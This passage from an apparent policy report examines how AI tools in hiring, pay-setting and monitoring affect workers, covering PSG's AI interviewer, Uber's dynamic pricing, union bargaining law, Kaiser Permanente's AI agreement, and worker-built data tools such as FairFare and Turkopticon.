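In the AI group, 9.73% of applicants got job offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a human. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in one for at least a month. In a survey, 3.30% of them reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a human. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI.

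This surprised PSG's recruiters, about half of whom had expected the AI's hires to stay for less time, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. In the transcripts, Anna covered more topics on average, and its questions drew out more of what recruiters look for. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a newer version of *Voice AI in Firms*, found no decline in new hires' productivity, so the extra offers don't seem to have gone to applicants who merely interviewed well.

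About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% ran into technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The recruiters are also affected third parties, since a company that automates interviews may need fewer of them.

Recruiters judged their own interviews in the human group but judged interviews they had not conducted in the AI group. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could do without AI. It is also unclear whether the extra offers would mean extra jobs if Anna interviewed every applicant. The recruiters applied a threshold rather than choosing a fixed number of applicants, but an employer with 50 vacancies can fill only 50. Jabarian took an unpaid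 advisory post at PSG after completing the study, but this is a minor concern because the experiment was pre-registered and the firm had no role in the analysis.

### When the buyer's aim helps

PSG judges its hiring by whether people start the job and stay for a month. Most applicants want the same thing. When the software collects better information, it helps good applicants whom a rushed interviewer would have rejected, whether or not the firm cares about them.

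Uber's old commission worked similarly. If a fare rose by £4, Uber got £1 and the driver got £3, so a system that found higher fares would have helped them both. Under dynamic pricing, Uber can raise the fare and keep the whole £4. Its software may be no better or worse at its job than before, but Uber can now use it to reduce the driver's pay without reducing the fare.

The other difference is who pays for waste. An applicant who quits after a week counts against PSG, while a driver waiting for a job costs Uber almost nothing. Suppose passengers need 53 hours of driving and drivers are logged in for 100 hours. At £36 per hour of driving, drivers average £19.08 per logged-in hour. Another ten logged-in hours would get passengers a car slightly sooner but lower that average to £17.35. If Uber had to pay £12 for each hour of waiting, those ten hours would cost it £120, and it would add them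 only if passengers valued the faster service enough. LanguageLine's interpreters, like the drivers, bore the cost of slow days, in their case through unpaid time off.

Poor software can harm both employers and applicants, even when their aims align. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a test of two recruitment platforms published in July 2026, found that the same algorithm gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts. It also scored generic AI-written CVs above human-written ones, even when the AI versions lacked obvious information. These errors hurt the employer as well as the best applicant, so the employer has good reason to fix them, but it seldom learns what became of the applicants it rejected.

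The same tool can also serve very different aims. An employer could tell a voice agent like Anna to find out the lowest wage each applicant would accept, and applicants would then lose money because the agent is good at drawing out information. Call centres already face this choice with their recordings. A company can use the recordings to train staff on the problems they struggle to solve, which helps both the worker and her employer. If it uses them to cut her bonus, it saves money at her expense, and her exhaustion costs the company money only if she calls in sick or quits.

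## Union bargaining and consultation over workplace AI

A call-centre worker can't decide on her own whether her employer uses recordings of her calls to train her or to cut her bonus. If she has a union, it can negotiate over this for all the workers. A union would also help the 500 workers in the earlier example, each of whom did best by letting the others pay for a steady schedule. But the law requires employers to negotiate only about certain subjects, which may not include some of the most important choices about software.

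### What an employer has to negotiate

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires most private employers whose workers have a union to bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects, and an employer generally can't change them until it has bargained to an agreement or a deadlock. Either side may raise other lawful topics, known as permissive subjects, but the other side can refuse to discuss them.

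Software that scores calls or sets shifts affects working conditions directly, so an employer probably has to bargain over it. In 1997 the federal labor board ruled that employers must bargain over hidden workplace cameras. The duty to bargain is less clear for a decision to invest in AI or to buy it from a particular vendor. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a company didn't have to bargain over closing part of its business for economic reasons, but did have to bargain over the effects on staff. By that reasoning, a hotel might have to negotiate severance pay for receptionists it replaces with a check-in agent, but not the purchase of the agent.

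Many of a buyer's aims are built into an AI system before any worker sees it. A union that can bargain only over the system's effects starts after management has chosen the vendor, the data and often what the software predicts.

The duty to bargain also doesn't require either side to agree. Suppose the union in the earlier example demands the steady schedule for four years, which is worth $240,000 to the workers and costs the employer $40,000. If the talks deadlock, the employer can impose the fragmented schedule, and the workers' main recourse is to strike. At $150 a day each, they would lose $75,000 in pay per day, so a four-day strike would cost them more than they could win. A credible threat to strike might be enough, since even one day could cost the employer more than $40,000. But few unions would strike over a schedule alone, so in practice they have to weigh demands about software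 against demands about wages.

German workers have a stronger right if they have elected a works council, which represents everyone at a workplace whether or not they belong to a union. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance, and German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so the employer can't go ahead alone after a deadlock. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI has been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

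The works council at one German telecom company used its position to get management to consult it before buying new technology and to outline the digital measures planned for the next two years. Management also agreed to use AI to improve working conditions while protecting workers' privacy.

Many smaller German workplaces have no works council, and where there is one, a tool that doesn't monitor anyone may not need its agreement. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court ruled that an employer could let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts without the council's agreement, partly because the employer couldn't see what they did there.

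### New European rules, mostly late

The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), they have the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. A driver whose pay had become as unpredictable as that of Uber's British drivers could find out what the software takes into account, but would have no right to a higher rate.

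Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) reported in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. They put the number of people in the EU who work through apps at about 43 million. Four countries met the deadline, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026) groups with the other three in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Unions told Stawiska's outlet, EUobserver, that some of the remaining countries planned to weaken existing labour laws.

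The EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system on them, but this duty gives workers no power to refuse the system. The high-risk category includes much of the software for hiring staff and judging their performance. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

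The Commission began consulting unions and employers in December 2025 on a Quality Jobs Act, which could extend rules on algorithmic management beyond app work. The act will create no duties for employers until the European Parliament and national governments adopt it.

### 150 hours of talks at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American non-profit that insures and treats about 12.9 million people, negotiated over AI much more broadly than American law seems to require. In August 2025 it reached an agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides reached the agreement.

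The researchers who observed the talks also had some involvement with the parties. Kochan had studied Kaiser's partnership with its unions since it began in 1997, and before bargaining started he presented his ideas about involving workers in AI decisions to both sides. The team attended some of the unions' private meetings but none of management's. Kaiser and the Alliance could comment on a draft before publication. The account is still fairly candid about what went badly.

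Kaiser already had an agreement protecting workers from layoffs caused by new technology, so the negotiators said little about job losses and could concentrate on how Kaiser chooses and uses AI. A union without that protection would probably have had to bargain for it first.

Seventeen union representatives and 17 managers met six times between May and August 2025, for two or three days each time. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before anyone defends a proposal. Speakers included Kaiser's head of AI, a surgeon who had introduced a surgical robot, and academics. The talks took more than 150 hours, or over 5,100 hours of the members' combined time, not counting preparation.

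### The argument over "early involvement"

Union members and managers at Kaiser both said they wanted workers involved early, but they disagreed about what "early" meant. Union members wanted to help define the problem before Kaiser chose a product. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when Kaiser started planning how to introduce a tool it had already chosen.

Suppose nurses at an advice line have too little time for difficult calls. If they help define the problem, they might ask for software that writes up their notes. But management might decide the problem is that calls take too long, and buy software that flags slow nurses. Nurses who join at the planning stage could then influence how slow a nurse must be to get flagged, but it would be too late to ask for the note-taking tool.

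Managers had practical objections. Purchases can involve confidential information, Kaiser's regions often buy technology separately, and evaluating a product takes technical knowledge. One manager warned that a contractual promise to involve workers from "inception" would lead to many grievances, because pilots start all over the organisation and nobody could agree on when each one began. This is a fair objection to the wording, but a contract could avoid the problem by tying involvement to an event with a date, such as asking vendors for bids.

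The union side also asked for an inventory of the AI Kaiser already used. Managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues think this was partly because decisions about technology were scattered, and note that few of the people who make them were present. But a union can't bargain over software it doesn't know about, and an organisation that handles millions of medical records should want such a list anyway.

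### What the agreement commits Kaiser to

The final text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), creates a national task force and gives new work to an existing network of local teams. Most of its commitments are qualified.

| Commitment | How the text qualifies it |
|---|---|
| Kaiser will incorporate employee input throughout a technology's life | The stages "may include" identifying the problem and designing the solution |
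| Humans can evaluate AI's output and intervene | "As appropriate" |
| A joint task force will discuss technology that affects two or more regions | It shares information and makes recommendations |
| Kaiser will tell unions about new AI for monitoring productivity or performance | "Per local practice", with disputes handled only under local contracts |
| Local teams will propose uses of technology | Kaiser has no duty to adopt or fund their ideas |

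The task force has five union and five management members. The text contains no voting rule or tie-breaker, which is consistent with a body that only advises. Neither side can veto a purchase. Under the text, task-force discussions don't replace any local bargaining rights workers already had.

A drafting note in the text agreed on 22 August records that the negotiators moved the words "hiring, performance evaluation and corrective action" from the section on ethical use to the list of topics that the task force may discuss. These are the uses that most directly affect a worker's pay and job.

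UFCW Local 324 (2025), one of the unions in the Alliance, told its members that they had secured language requiring Kaiser to notify unions of new AI monitoring tools. This helps workers who would otherwise learn about a tool from a bad score. But the clause covers technology that "will be implemented", so it excludes tools already in use, and unions may hear about a new tool only after management has decided to use it. The clause may also not cover an update that adds a scoring feature to old software, unless both sides agree that the update counts as new technology.

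The local teams, known as unit-based teams, are the most unusual part of the agreement. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of them, in which front-line staff and their managers meet regularly to improve how their department works. The agreement gives them training in innovation and a better database for sharing projects. A team might notice that nurses type the same information into two systems and ask for software that lets them enter it once. Kaiser would then be buying a tool to solve a problem workers had identified. Kochan and colleagues hope that such a large customer could also influence what vendors build.

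If each team submitted one idea a year and each idea took two hours to assess, Kaiser would need three or four people working full time to assess them. The negotiators couldn't agree on which body should do this work, so they left the question to the task force. If ideas sit unread in a database, staff will presumably stop submitting them.

### Two strikes and a ratification

The talks about AI were friendlier than the talks about pay. Alliance unions held a five-day strike in October 2025. In January 2026, a union of nurses and other clinicians in Southern California and Hawaii began a strike that lasted four weeks according to Kochan and colleagues and five according to Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026). The unions eventually accepted a 21.5% raise over four years, the figure Kaiser had offered in early October.

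Kaiser also left the national talks in which the Alliance's unions negotiated together. In a petition, *The Alliance will not be divided! It’s time for a fair contract!*, the Alliance of Health Care Unions accused Kaiser of walking away on 15 December and refusing to bargain in good faith. Kaiser's human resources executives, Holmes and Peasnall (2026), wrote in *Alliance union agreements ratified* that a January decision to move the unresolved topics to local tables had broken the gridlock. American law generally treats joint bargaining by several unions as an optional subject of bargaining, so Kaiser may have been free to leave the national table, provided it kept bargaining with each union.

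In April 2026, Kaiser announced that workers had ratified 52 local contracts covering more than 61,000 employees. Each includes the AI agreement as an addendum. Both sides kept the agreement through a bitter dispute, but it relies on partnership bodies whose future is now uncertain. Kaiser wants to "modernize" the partnership, and the two sides have agreed to meet about how to "reconstitute" it.

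The agreement has produced few results so far. The task force was due by about mid-August, 120 days after ratification, and in July Kochan and colleagues still listed its launch as a next step. In late September, MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* reported that Kaiser was upgrading the database of team projects. A fair test of the agreement is whether Kaiser has changed or dropped a tool because workers objected, but it is too early to expect many such cases.

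### Clauses that other unions have won

Kochan and colleagues consider Kaiser's agreement stronger on continuing collaboration than on "guardrails to protect employees", perhaps because local contracts cover those. Other unions have won narrower promises that are easier to enforce. The table gives an example of each main kind of clause.

| Kind of clause | Example | What it leaves to the employer |
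|---|---|---|
| Notice | Las Vegas casino hotels: up to six months' warning of new technology that may affect jobs | Whether to introduce it |
| Consent | Film and television actors: a studio needs permission to create and use a digital replica | Whether to ask, and what to offer |
| Limits on monitoring | The same hotels: privacy protections against tracking technology | Other ways of measuring work |
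| Job security | Kaiser: protection from layoffs caused by technology | How it redesigns the job |
| Share of gains | Kaiser: bonuses when savings help to meet certain targets | Which savings to pursue |
| Joint trial | Pennsylvania: a pilot with the SEIU union on how state employees might use AI, followed by an evaluation | What to do with the results |

The hotel clauses come from contracts that the Culinary Union, part of the hospitality union UNITE HERE, won in 2023. The contracts also entitle workers who lose their jobs to technology to $2,000 in severance for each year of service, so a recent hire gets very little. A hotel that replaces 20 receptionists with ten years' service each would owe them $400,000. If the new system saves $30,000 a year per receptionist, the savings cover the severance in eight months, so the clause compensates workers but does little to discourage the purchase.

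A consent clause is stronger because the worker can refuse, though an actor with few offers may not feel able to turn a studio down. Consent also works only for tools that an employer can use on one person at a time, such as a digital copy of someone's face. A collective decision makes more sense for shared systems, such as scheduling software for 500 people, because one refusal would either change nothing or block the system for everyone.

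In 2023 the film and television studios at first refused to negotiate the limits on AI that the Writers Guild of America proposed, and offered annual meetings about technology instead. After a strike of almost five months, they agreed to disclose any AI-generated material they gave writers and not to require writers to use AI. The proposed meetings resembled a weak version of Kaiser's task force, which may be why the writers held out for rules.

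Notice clauses matter most when someone outside the company can enforce them. The news organisation Politico had promised its journalists' union 60 days' notice of AI that would materially affect their jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that its use of two AI products had broken the contract. Because these promises were in the contract, the journalists only had to show that Politico had broken them, not that AI was bad for readers or for their careers.

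### An experiment in three German manufacturers

Contracts record what a union won, but not whether workers or the employer ended up better off. An OECD study, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), examined outcomes for both sides in an experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms. The workers used a simulation of an algorithmic management system, and changes to the simulation affected the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs.

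Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how the system should operate. They agreed on a design that they thought would preserve the firm's productivity gains while improving job quality. In the earlier two-schedule example, the equivalent would be a third schedule that was worth nearly 100 to the employer and harmed the workers by much less than 80. Consultation could plausibly lead to such options, because workers know which features of a system bother them and managers know which ones save money.

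The evidence is still thin, because the finding rests on the participants' own judgement of a simulated system. The study does not show whether workers would accept the agreed design after a year of using it, or whether managers would keep it after missing a quarterly target. The managers were also used to a law that requires the works council's agreement on monitoring technology, so they had good reason to compromise. American managers who could impose their own design might listen less carefully. Milanez calls for research with more participants and in other industries and countries.

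A field trial could answer more of these questions. A company introducing the same software at 40 sites could consult workers about its settings at a random half of them and use the vendor's defaults at the rest. Comparing output, hourly pay, sick days and resignations between the two groups over the next year would show whether consultation had helped and who had benefited.

### The case for flexibility

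Kaiser's managers raised speed more often than any other interest. They argued that slow decisions could harm patients, frustrate staff and put Kaiser behind its competitors. They also doubted that busy union representatives could give timely advice on unfamiliar technology. Some managers privately told the researchers that existing joint committees produced little of value, and they saw no reason to expect more from one on AI.

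Union members replied that leaving workers out also causes delays. Some described tools that Kaiser had bought without asking the people who would use them, or had introduced without acting on their advice. Managers accepted that involving workers too little could lead to costly rework.

The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody at Kaiser seems to have measured. Suppose a tool would save an employer $50,000 a month, and consulting workers would delay it by two months, at a cost of $100,000. If a failed introduction would cost $1 million, consultation pays for itself when it reduces the chance of failure by more than ten percentage points. Consultation probably won't pay for itself when a tool is cheap and easy to withdraw, so a sensible agreement would let the employer try such tools quickly and consult workers before expanding them.

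The employer's figure can also overstate what a delay costs. If $20,000 of the $50,000 monthly saving comes from lower bonuses, workers keep that money during the delay, and the combined loss to the employer and workers is $30,000 a month. An employer has a stronger complaint about slow consultation when the tool saves time or prevents errors than when it mainly shifts money from workers to the employer.

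Bargaining is slow compared with AI development. The Alliance began preparing in early 2024, settled the text in August 2025 and ratified it in spring 2026. Developers released several generations of models during that time, and the contracts last four years. Clauses that name a particular technology will become outdated, so a clause that covers any software affecting pay, discipline or schedules, whatever the vendor calls it, should last longer.

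### Few members and little expertise

Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and about 6% in the private sector. Most workers managed by software therefore have no union contract that could include a clause on AI. Kochan and colleagues suggest that non-union firms could copy Kaiser's teams, but question whether managers would give much weight to staff without collective power.

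The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-aligned think tank, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* on 30 November 2026 with partners including the technology arm of the AFL-CIO union federation. The brief calls on Congress to make organising easier. It argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them act on that knowledge by winning limits on surveillance or protection from displacement. It supports the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would, among other things, fine employers for violating workers' right to organise. The labor board can currently order an employer to bargain but can't fine it for refusing.

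The argument that workers need a counterweight is convincing, because wages and quitting do little to restrain many employers. It is less certain how much of the benefit would concern AI, since a stronger union might reasonably use its leverage to raise pay instead. The bill's prospects are also poor. In *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining*, Rhinehart (2026), a former AFL-CIO general counsel, complains that Republicans have repeatedly blocked such legislation and that President Trump has destroyed the labor board's independence. Democrats will control Congress from January, but the president could veto the bill.

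Even many more union members might not be enough, according to the Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*. In the two-schedule example, an employer that agrees to the steady schedule on its own gives up $10,000 a year that its non-union competitors keep. Sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate terms for a whole industry, could require every employer in the industry to offer the steady schedule. None would then lose ground to the others, and vendors would have a reason to design for it. The studios' agreements with writers and actors work roughly this way. However, industry-wide terms are slower to change and may not fit an unusual workplace, which is the employers' objection again on a larger scale.

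American unions have fewer rights to employer-funded experts than German works councils do, and some have turned to AI companies for help. The AFL-CIO and several national unions run joint programmes with companies including Microsoft and OpenAI to educate members and share ideas for better tools. These programmes may be useful, but a company that hopes to sell software to employers is not an ideal source of advice on when unions should refuse it. Kaiser's agreement lets a task force bring in academics, who have less commercial interest in whether the software is adopted.

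### Patients at the other end of the call

Some nurses on Kaiser's advice lines belong to a different union, the California Nurses Association, which began negotiating a contract for 25,000 nurses in July 2026. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), seven current and former nurses said that managers routinely criticised staff who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, and that AI systems had rated their empathy and tone of voice. One nurse wanted to stay and comfort an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer, but held back for fear of a lower score. Kaiser denies using average call times to assess performance and says that humans oversee its tools.

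In that case the nurse and the patient wanted the same thing, and a limit on monitoring would have helped both. But workers and patients don't always want the same thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that Kaiser would gain 10 from a tool that answers simple medical questions, its workers would lose 40 and patients would gain 100. Kaiser and its workers would lose 30 between them, so Kaiser and the union could agree to reject the tool, even though the three groups together would gain 70. They could also agree to adopt a tool from which Kaiser would gain 30 and the workers 10, but patients would lose 60.

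Kaiser and the Alliance both named good patient care as a shared aim, and nurses have a professional duty to provide it. But none of the ten seats on the task force is reserved for a patient. When saving money and protecting jobs both conflict with what patients need, patients depend on a task force member to speak up for them.

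## Tools commissioned by workers, patients and tenants

Patients have no reserved seat on Kaiser's task force, but patients, drivers and tenants can get software of their own. They are then the users, and perhaps the buyers, so a directly aligned tool pursues their goals and not the company's. The best-documented worker-side tools, which are not AI agents, gather records of pay and hours so that workers can calculate what the company doesn't tell them.

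Whoever commissions a tool also chooses what it measures. Binns and colleagues showed 15 drivers a graph of hourly pay calculated with and without waiting time, and the drivers called the version that included waiting "the real line".

### Rebuilding Uber's pay records

Uber drivers in Britain can't work out the company's share of a fare from the app. Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports after it introduced dynamic pricing, and it forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. One driver who did ask learned that a passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. The split varies so much that drivers can't infer Uber's usual share from a single trip.

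Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit that partnered with Binns and colleagues, gets around this with data-protection law. People in Britain and the EU can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. A driver authorises Worker Info Exchange to make the request, and Uber typically sends back 40 to 45 files. Staff prepared the raw files on one laptop in the group's office and gave the researchers records without names. The files don't give each trip an identifying number, so the researchers matched fares to payments by their timestamps. They then divided the driver's payment by the fare to calculate the driver's share of each trip.

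The same files can contain the profiles and scores that a company attaches to a worker, so a request can also reveal some of its surveillance. But the company controls what the files contain. In February 2022 the field that had held the passenger's fare stopped matching what passengers paid, and it matched again only when dynamic pricing began a year later. The researchers therefore couldn't calculate Uber's share for the year just before dynamic pricing, the change they were studying. One innocent explanation is that Uber was rearranging its payments after losing a Supreme Court case.

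Some drivers get much less data. Swissinfo's *'I'll be AI's worst nightmare'* describes Brahim Ben Ali, a former driver from near Lille who says Uber refused his requests for data or answered them only in part. He later worked with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers use their data rights. Binns and colleagues warn that getting answers often takes lawyers and complaints to regulators, which few drivers could manage alone.

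Uber has since begun showing British drivers its average share of fares each week, but not its share of each trip's fare. *Unpacking Uber & Lyft's Predatory 'Take Rates'* (2025), by the American workers' advocacy group NELP, reports that in early 2025 Uber stopped publishing its global share with its quarterly results.

Worker Info Exchange has moved on to litigation. In November 2025 it sent Uber a formal letter demanding an end to AI-driven pay, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's notice *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025). It filed a collective claim in Amsterdam in September 2026. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm* reports that the claim covers about 241,000 drivers and seeks damages and an order to stop the practice. Uber rejects the allegations and says it doesn't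 adjust offers to an individual driver's behaviour.

The pooled records may be less useful in court than in a campaign. WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, which drivers sign to join the claim, defines their financial loss as the difference between what they earned and what they would have earned without dynamic pay. Binns and colleagues couldn't isolate that difference.

### FairFare and the Colorado law

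The Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a university-based group launched in 2022, built a similar tool for American drivers, who can't use European data law. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the project began after a Colorado union failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some of the union's organisers thought legislators had trusted the platforms' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data.

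The researchers first suggested that drivers put a QR code in their cars and ask passengers to enter the fare. Union members pointed out that one passenger complaint could get a driver removed from the app. FairFare instead asks drivers to log in through Argyle, a company that retrieves pay records for gig workers. To check Argyle's figures, two team members booked rides with each other, one as the passenger and one as the driver.

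The Colorado union recruited 45 drivers, who contributed 76,625 trips. On average, the passenger paid $24.71 and Uber kept $7.44, or 30%. In a survey, drivers guessed that Uber was keeping 55% and thought 21% would be fair. The tool supported their complaint but also showed that they had greatly overestimated Uber's share.

The 30% figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers left out trips on which Uber lost money. If Uber keeps 30% of the price on nine trips and loses 20% on a tenth trip at the same price, it keeps 25% overall, but leaving out the tenth trip gives 30%. The British study included loss-making trips.

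Colorado passed a transparency law in June 2024. Since February 2025, it has required platforms to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Platforms must also show the destination and expected pay before a driver accepts a trip, according to CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success*, a post by the Observatory's team at Princeton. The law doesn't set a minimum pay rate or limit the platform's share.

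It's hard to say how much FairFare contributed. The organisers said it had helped them argue for transparency, but Calacci and colleagues interviewed only two of them, and acknowledge that partners may be reluctant to criticise. One of the researchers also works part-time for the union. The organisers found extreme cases, such as trips on which Uber kept at least 80%, more persuasive than averages. When the data didn't support their argument, they looked for other data. A tool commissioned by workers serves its commissioner too, so its findings need the same scrutiny as Uber's.

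OnLabor's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* says most attempts to pass similar laws in other states have not yet succeeded, and describes intense opposition from the companies. FairFare grew to more than 500 drivers and 800,000 trips by late 2024, and Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Workers' Algorithm Observatory (WAO)* listed the group as active in June 2026.

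### Logging hours, reviewing clients and reading contracts

WeClock, a free phone app, lets workers record their hours, breaks, commutes and evening use of work apps. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector unions, helped develop it during the pandemic. Suppose each of 200 employees spends 20 minutes every weekday evening on unpaid email. That looks trivial in one person's log, but across the group it adds up to about 333 unpaid hours a week, roughly nine full-time jobs.

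Bectu's *Workers taking control of our own data* reports that the British union was impressed by its first test of WeClock. It lists ways the app could help campaigns but gives no results from one. *WeClock* is still available on the App Store, with a promise that the data stays under the worker's control. This makes the app safer to use, but it also means that a union sees only the data members choose to send. That data may be unrepresentative, since the most overworked members may be the keenest to send it or too tired to do so.

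Turkopticon began as a place for workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to review the clients who posted small online tasks. Clients could reject finished work and keep it without paying. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes a client that rejected everything some workers had done for it, which lowered their approval ratings. Most clients required workers to have a rating of at least 99%.

A worker with 5,000 approved tasks and 20 rejected ones has a rating of 99.6%. If one client then rejects 200 more, her rating falls to 95.8%, and she needs 16,780 approvals in a row to get back to 99%. A colleague's warning about that client could save her months of work.

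Reviews couldn't restore a suspended account. After a decision in 2019, Turkopticon became a worker-led non-profit and started raising suspensions and mass rejections with Amazon. By 2021 it had got a wrongly suspended worker reinstated for the first time, an organiser told the Tech Workers Coalition (2021). Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to a notice quoted by FlowingData. Turkopticon had already announced in its *Breaking News* that it would help workers on every data-work platform, so it still has work to do even though its original review site now has little use.

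Unions could also use language models to search their own contracts and grievance records. Kaiser's AI agreement leaves notice of new monitoring tools to "local practice" under 52 separate contracts. If a union officer needs four hours per contract to find and compare the relevant clauses, the job takes 208 hours. If a model finds the clauses and the officer spends half an hour checking each contract, it takes 26. A model could also find past grievances similar to a member's. But an officer who checks only the clauses the model found won't notice the ones it missed. The employer can also buy the same model to prepare its reply.

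### Who pays for the tools

An employer can pay for scheduling software with the wages it saves. Workers gain from the better evidence their own tools provide only if it leads to higher pay or a new rule, which may take years and also benefits colleagues who contributed nothing. These tools have therefore relied on grants, unions and goodwill.

| Tool | Money and labour | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
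| Uber audit by Binns and colleagues | An Oxford research programme, and four foundations that support Worker Info Exchange | Uber's answers to data requests |
| FairFare, by the Workers' Algorithm Observatory | A Mozilla grant and university researchers | Argyle's access to Uber accounts |
| WeClock, developed with UNI Global Union | Unions, technologists and researchers | Workers who keep logging and agree to share |
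| Turkopticon | Workers, with software help from graduate students and tech workers | A platform willing to respond |

Subscriptions would work only if many people paid. If the 258 drivers in the British study each paid £5 a month, they would raise £15,480 a year, less than one researcher's salary. At the same rate, all of Uber's roughly 100,000 British drivers would raise £6 million a year, but each could wait for the others to pay.

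Innsworth Capital, a commercial funder, is financing the Amsterdam claim. Drivers pay nothing if they lose. If they win, Innsworth gets its costs back and a success fee of up to 25% of their compensation, or 22.5% for union members. Worker Info Exchange's Dutch foundation will try to make Uber pay the costs and the fee. If Uber doesn't have to pay them, a driver awarded €1,000 could owe €250 plus a share of the costs.

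Innsworth's share of any damages is a reasonable price for a case that no driver could afford alone, but it gives the funder interests that can differ from the drivers'. Innsworth earns nothing from an order that makes Uber change its software, though such an order might be worth more than damages to someone who plans to drive for another ten years. The contract partly protects drivers by letting the foundation decide strategy independently, in what it considers their best interest. Drivers also release the foundation and the funder from liability for anything short of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct, and accept the risk that their individual claims expire in the meantime.

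### Patients' appeals

AI tools for patients have a more obvious selling point, because one successful insurance appeal can be worth thousands of dollars to the patient. By 2025, services such as Fight Health Insurance, Counterforce Health and Claimable were helping patients draft appeals. A language model can compare the reason for a denial with the plan's criteria, find the relevant passages in the medical records and write the letter. This should help most when the insurer denied coverage because something was missing from the file.

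Success rates are weak evidence of how good these tools are. In Medicare Advantage, more than 80% of appeals succeeded in 2023, mostly without any such tool, so a vendor whose customers won 80% of the time would be doing no better than average.

A tool can also appear to improve results because it takes stronger cases. Suppose strong cases win 90% of the time and weak ones 30%, whoever writes the letter. If half of ordinary appeals are strong, 60% succeed. If a tool turns away most weak cases, so that five in six of its appeals are strong, 80% succeed. Its success rate is 20 percentage points higher, although its letters make no difference.

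A tool could also help more patients even as the success rate of appeals falls. If 100 people appeal and 80% win, 80 get their treatment. If a free tool persuades 400 people to appeal and only 60% win, 240 get it. A fair test would be to offer the tool to a random half of patients who had just received a denial, then count how many in each half eventually got the treatment, including those who never appealed.

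Some denials can't be challenged with a letter. In Medicare's pilot, a tool could improve a resubmitted request, but it can't be used to appeal for a patient who went without the procedure.

### Tenants' agents

There is much less evidence on tools for tenants, and the discussion is mostly about what agents might do. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne reports a suggestion by Ben Manning, an economist at MIT, that someone could use an AI agent instead of a broker to find and secure an apartment. LaMontagne also mentions negotiating a lease, which many people skip because it seems too much trouble.

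An agent that searches the whole city will help a tenant whose landlord charges more than nearby landlords do. It will help much less if they all use the same pricing software. In the earlier example of two half-coordinated buildings on one street, both landlords keep the rent at $2,000 even though a fifth of their apartments are empty, so the agent can't find a cheaper one by comparing their prices.

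The empty apartments give a tenant's agent some bargaining power. Letting one for $1,900 still earns the landlord $900 a month after running costs. But if his 80 existing tenants have agents that detect the discount and win it for all of them, he loses $8,000 a month. He might quietly give a discount to one tenant with an agent, but refuse to negotiate once every tenant has one.

Tenants could also pool their leases, as drivers pool their trips, to find out whether identical apartments have different rents. Unlike British drivers, tenants have a document that shows the full price paid.

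### The argument that everyone could bargain

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues make the broader case for such agents. They start from the cost of using a market, which includes learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps them. Software may come to do these jobs very cheaply. People would then use agents both to replace human brokers and to try things they otherwise never would.

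Suppose an employer underpays a worker by $8, and she lets it go because a complaint would take her an hour. An agent that can check her payslip and write the complaint for ten cents makes the $8 worth pursuing, just as cheap software makes it worthwhile for an employer to split a shift to gain $3. An agent could also narrow the gap in experience between a tenant, who may sign a lease every few years, and the company that manages her building, which signs them every day.

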